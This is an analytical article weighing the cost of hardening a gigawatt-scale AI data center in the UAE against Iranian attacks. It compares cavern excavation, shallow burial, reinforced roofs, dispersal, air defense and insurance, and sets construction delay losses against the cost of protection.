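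The overrun allowance is 36 percent, the amount by which Jurong exceeded its budget. Singapore's government had set aside S$700 million, according to *Minister Lim Hng Kiang at the Ground-breaking Ceremony*. The Jurong cavern price in the higher case already includes the overrun, so the allowance applies only to the other items in that column.

Burying a gigawatt would therefore add about 8 to 18 percent to a $30 billion project. Hall's extra $1,000 per square foot gives $3.3 billion for the same floor area, and Patrikeev's percentage gives $1.8 to $3.6 billion. The three methods share little data, so their rough agreement is encouraging. American prices should be a fair guide to the UAE, since GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds similar total costs in the two countries. GovAI calls these figures provisional.

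Much stronger protection would cost far more. Cheyenne Mountain cost about $5,800 in today's money per cubic meter of rock removed, about 16 times the rate at Jurong. That price included steel buildings on springs, blast doors and generators, and small projects cost more per cubic meter. Still, at the same rate, excavating the 4 million cubic meters needed for a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion, as much as the chips.

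### How depth and rock change the bill

Building deeper inside a mountain adds little to the cost. At Jurong's price, a tunnel 10 meters wide and 8 meters high costs about $28,000 per meter. Suppose a site has six tunnels for trucks, pipes and cables, dug into a hillside that rises at 30 degrees. Increasing the cover from 55 to 110 meters, roughly the difference between resisting one GBU-57 and resisting six that hit the same hole, makes each tunnel 95 meters longer. The six extensions together cost about $16 million, or 0.05 percent of the project.

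Increasing the cover from 55 to 420 meters, enough for spring-mounted racks to survive a one-megaton explosion on the surface, would add only about $100 million. Longer pipes and hotter rock would raise that figure somewhat. A mountain that large is hard to find near a power supply, and the explosion would still destroy the coolers outside.

Trucks need a ramp to reach a site under flat ground. At a slope of 1 in 8, going 50 meters deeper adds 400 meters to each ramp, or about $22 million for two ramps. The shafts must also be longer, and pumps have to lift groundwater farther for as long as the site operates.

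Rock quality matters much more. The gap between the Fujairah and Jurong prices comes to about $0.9 billion for a gigawatt. Amberg Engineering describes Jurong's rock as severely folded and faulted, with layers of sandstone, mudstone and shale that weather differently. In such rock, builders need more bolts and concrete and may have to dig more, narrower caverns. Poor rock also gives less protection because bombs penetrate it more deeply.

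Abu Dhabi city stands on weak rock with salty groundwater close to the surface, so deep caverns there would probably cost more than Jurong's. Fujairah has hard rock, large power stations and a coast for seawater cooling. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the war has already disrupted its port.

The excavated rock also needs to be disposed of. Blasting expands 4 million cubic meters of solid rock to about 6 million, or around 500,000 truckloads. Singapore used Jurong's rock for land reclamation and paving roads. Until a buyer takes the rock away, satellites can see the heap, and an attacker can use its size to estimate roughly how much space lies underground.

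### The price of delay

Delay may cost an AI company more than digging. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center over 12 years and calculated how much value its owner would lose by opening late. The table multiplies their results by ten to represent a gigawatt.

| Delay | Value lost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $5.4 billion |
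| 18 months | $8.8 billion |

A gigawatt at full capacity would bring in nearly $2 billion a month by the same model. The losses are smaller than the missing revenue because the owner only postpones most of the income and running costs. These figures depend on high computing prices and would shrink if those prices fell.

A late cavern adds a separate expense because chips lose value in storage. Companies replace chips every three to six years, so $21 billion to $24 billion of them would lose about $3.5 billion to $8 billion in value during a year in a warehouse. An owner can avoid most of this loss by having the chips delivered last, as most owners do now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chip designers may fix delivery dates, which would make a tunneling delay much more expensive.

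Hall expects a new underground data center to take more than three years. The Carnegie study estimates about 22 months from approval to first operation for a surface site in the UAE, not counting delays from the war, so burial would add at least 14 months. A rough schedule for a mountain site gives a similar total of about 34 months. Crews might need a year to dig the access tunnels, then ten months to excavate a cavern of 150,000 cubic meters at 500 cubic meters a day, and another year to fit out the first halls.

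The delays at Jurong are a reason to doubt that schedule. Chia reports six years of planning and eight of construction, with about 1,700 workers. The government had expected to open the caverns in 2011, but the first ones opened in 2014 and JTC completed the project in 2017. A data center developer could dig from more tunnels at once, but skilled crews may be scarce. According to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), Dubai may also put some of its new airport's infrastructure underground, which could increase demand for those crews.

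A delay of 12 to 18 months would cost $5.4 billion to $8.8 billion, more than the caverns. Together, the delay and the caverns would cost $8 billion to $14 billion, or roughly a quarter to a half of the original $30 billion.

An owner can avoid much of that loss by opening surface halls while crews dig. The caverns could also open one at a time. In some countries, burial might add almost no delay, because developers already wait so long for a grid connection and could dig in the meantime. The Carnegie study estimates 40 months to first operation in South Korea and 42 in Germany. South Korea also has a neighbor with a large missile force, so it may be a better candidate for underground AI data centers than the UAE, where speed is one of the main attractions.

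### Thicker roofs and shallow burial

Protection against drones alone is far cheaper. If all of a gigawatt's floor area were on one story, a roof 1.6 meters thick would require 500,000 cubic meters of concrete. At about $600 per cubic meter, including steel and installation, the roof would cost $0.3 billion. Stronger walls, columns and foundations might double that cost. Adding spare chillers and walls around the transformers and pumps could bring the total to about $0.8 billion, or less than 3 percent of the project's cost.

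Fattah and colleagues report that Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that features such as perimeter walls and server protection add 5 to 7 percent to costs. If that percentage applies only to buildings, power and cooling, the added cost is $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion. If it also applies to the chips, the added cost is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, which seems too much for walls and panels.

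Andrei Bezrukov, who heads a Russian center for drone technology, suggests building data centers just below the surface, with earth banked over the site, a strengthened roof and protected plant equipment (Govorit Moskva, *Эксперт предложил «заглубить» дата-центры*, 2026). He considers new deep excavation slow and expensive, but has no objection to using existing cavities.

His idea suits flat desert well. A two-story concrete box holding a gigawatt of computing would have a roof of about 155,000 square meters. With a roof 2 meters thick and 11 to 14 meters of compacted soil on top, the box should survive a ballistic missile that explodes on contact. The concrete, digging and waterproofing would cost perhaps $600 million, and protected links for cooling and power would bring the total to between $1 billion and $2 billion.

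| Protection for one gigawatt | Heaviest weapon it should stop | Extra construction cost | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick roof and protected plant | One-way attack drone | $0.8 billion | Up to 3 months |
| Shallow burial under soil | Ballistic missile exploding on contact | $1–2 billion | 3–6 months |
| Caverns in good rock | 30,000 lb penetrator | $2.4–5.3 billion | 12–18 months |

The delays for the first two rows are guesses, but three extra months would cost more than the thick roof, so the designer should include the roof from the start.

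Iran has attacked Gulf data centers with drones and, by its own account, missiles. It has no bomber force that could drop heavy penetrators on Abu Dhabi. Shallow burial therefore looks like better value than building inside a mountain for most of the UAE's campus, unless Iran develops missile warheads that can penetrate the ground before exploding. Neither option would protect most of the coolers, which would remain in the open.

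### The argument over whether to pay

Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure is "vitally necessary." Part of his reasoning is that Gulf states marketed themselves to foreign companies as safe places and now have to reassure partners and investors as well as stop drones.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. He thinks burying cloud companies' very large sites would cost too much and strengthening existing ones would take a long time. Experience in the Gulf supports his point about data. Iran had hit only a handful of the region's 233 data centers, and companies moved their major workloads elsewhere, according to the research firm DC Byte in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers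 may be overblown*.

Copies of data do not replace lost computing capacity, so moving the work required spare computers elsewhere. The Gulf's cloud services were small enough for other regions to absorb, but a customer who lost a gigawatt of AI chips would have trouble finding another gigawatt to rent. Keeping a second gigawatt idle would cost another $30 billion, at least five times as much as putting the first in a mountain.

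Spreading the same chips over several sites costs much less than duplicating them, and it limits what a single attack can destroy. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, argues in Vesti's *Уроки Бахрейна* (2026) that separating data centers by 100 to 300 kilometers no longer works, because attackers now go after all the sites of one company or country. Distance doesn't hide a site, but dispersal is still useful because an attacker needs more weapons to destroy five sites than one, and each site can lose its chillers without stopping the others.

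Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarizes, would put data centers under the air defenses that already protect oil refineries and desalination plants. Marks considers data centers no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than those facilities. This could be the quickest option, and it protects the coolers and substations as well as the chips. Data centers would also share the cost with everything else in the area. But interceptors run out, and a few drones usually get through. Air defense also works best when sites are close together, which conflicts with the UAE's plan to spread them out. Stargate UAE may have good air defense because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, but Iran has attacked that base.

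In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) opposes the more drastic option of moving AI work out of the region and disputes the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

If an owner borrows at 8 percent and spreads the caverns' cost of $2.4 billion to $5.3 billion over 15 to 20 years, the life ServerNews gives for an underground data center, the payments come to about $0.25 billion to $0.6 billion a year. Replacing all the chips in a gigawatt would cost around $22 billion, so burial pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of losing all of them by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Including the cost of a 12- to 18-month delay raises that threshold to between about 3.5 and 7.5 points. For the $0.8 billion roof, the threshold is about 0.4 points before any delay.

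Real attacks rarely destroy every chip, and chips lose value as they age, so the true thresholds are higher, although counting lost revenue lowers them. A handful of strikes among 233 data centers is a rate of around 2 percent in a year of war, but Iran's armed forces singled out Stargate UAE by name in a video in April, so its risk is surely above average. On these figures, a drone-proof roof is easy to justify in the Gulf, while the case for deep caverns depends on how long the owner expects the danger to last.

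Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring $30 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year. If caverns made that insurance unnecessary, the savings would cover their construction cost in two to four years. But insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, so a policy that large might not exist. In the study's scenario for a long war, premiums are only 1 percent of the capital cost, or $300 million a year, and the savings would take 8 to 18 years to cover construction. Owners would probably still need some insurance for the coolers and power equipment outside.

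The UAE's idea of reserving mountains for the most sensitive data avoids the worst of these costs. At the same rate per megawatt, putting 50 megawatts in a cavern would cost about $120 million to $270 million. The total might be twice that, because even a small site needs two portals, blast doors and separate cooling routes. Even then, it would be under 2 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE, and the rest of the campus could open before the tunneling was finished.
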